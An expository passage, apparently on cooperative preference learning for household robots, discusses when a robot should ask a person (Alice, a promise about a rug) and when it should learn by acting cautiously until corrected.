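The rug is the clearest case for combining sources. A general model has no information about the promise, but it can include promises among the possible reasons for a detour, and the cooperative approach needs a prior that includes them. The robot can then ask Alice whether she or anyone else minds about the rug. Her answer would cover changes that no recording of her could, such as what to do when her flatmate moves out.

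Asking people how the robot should move works less well. The students in the driving simulator often misidentified their own driving style. Similarly, Alice may not know how fast she wants a robot to carry a pot until she has seen one do it, and her flatmate may not know how close is too close. The robot can find out by carrying cold water slowly and keeping further away than any recording suggests it needs to, until they tell it otherwise.
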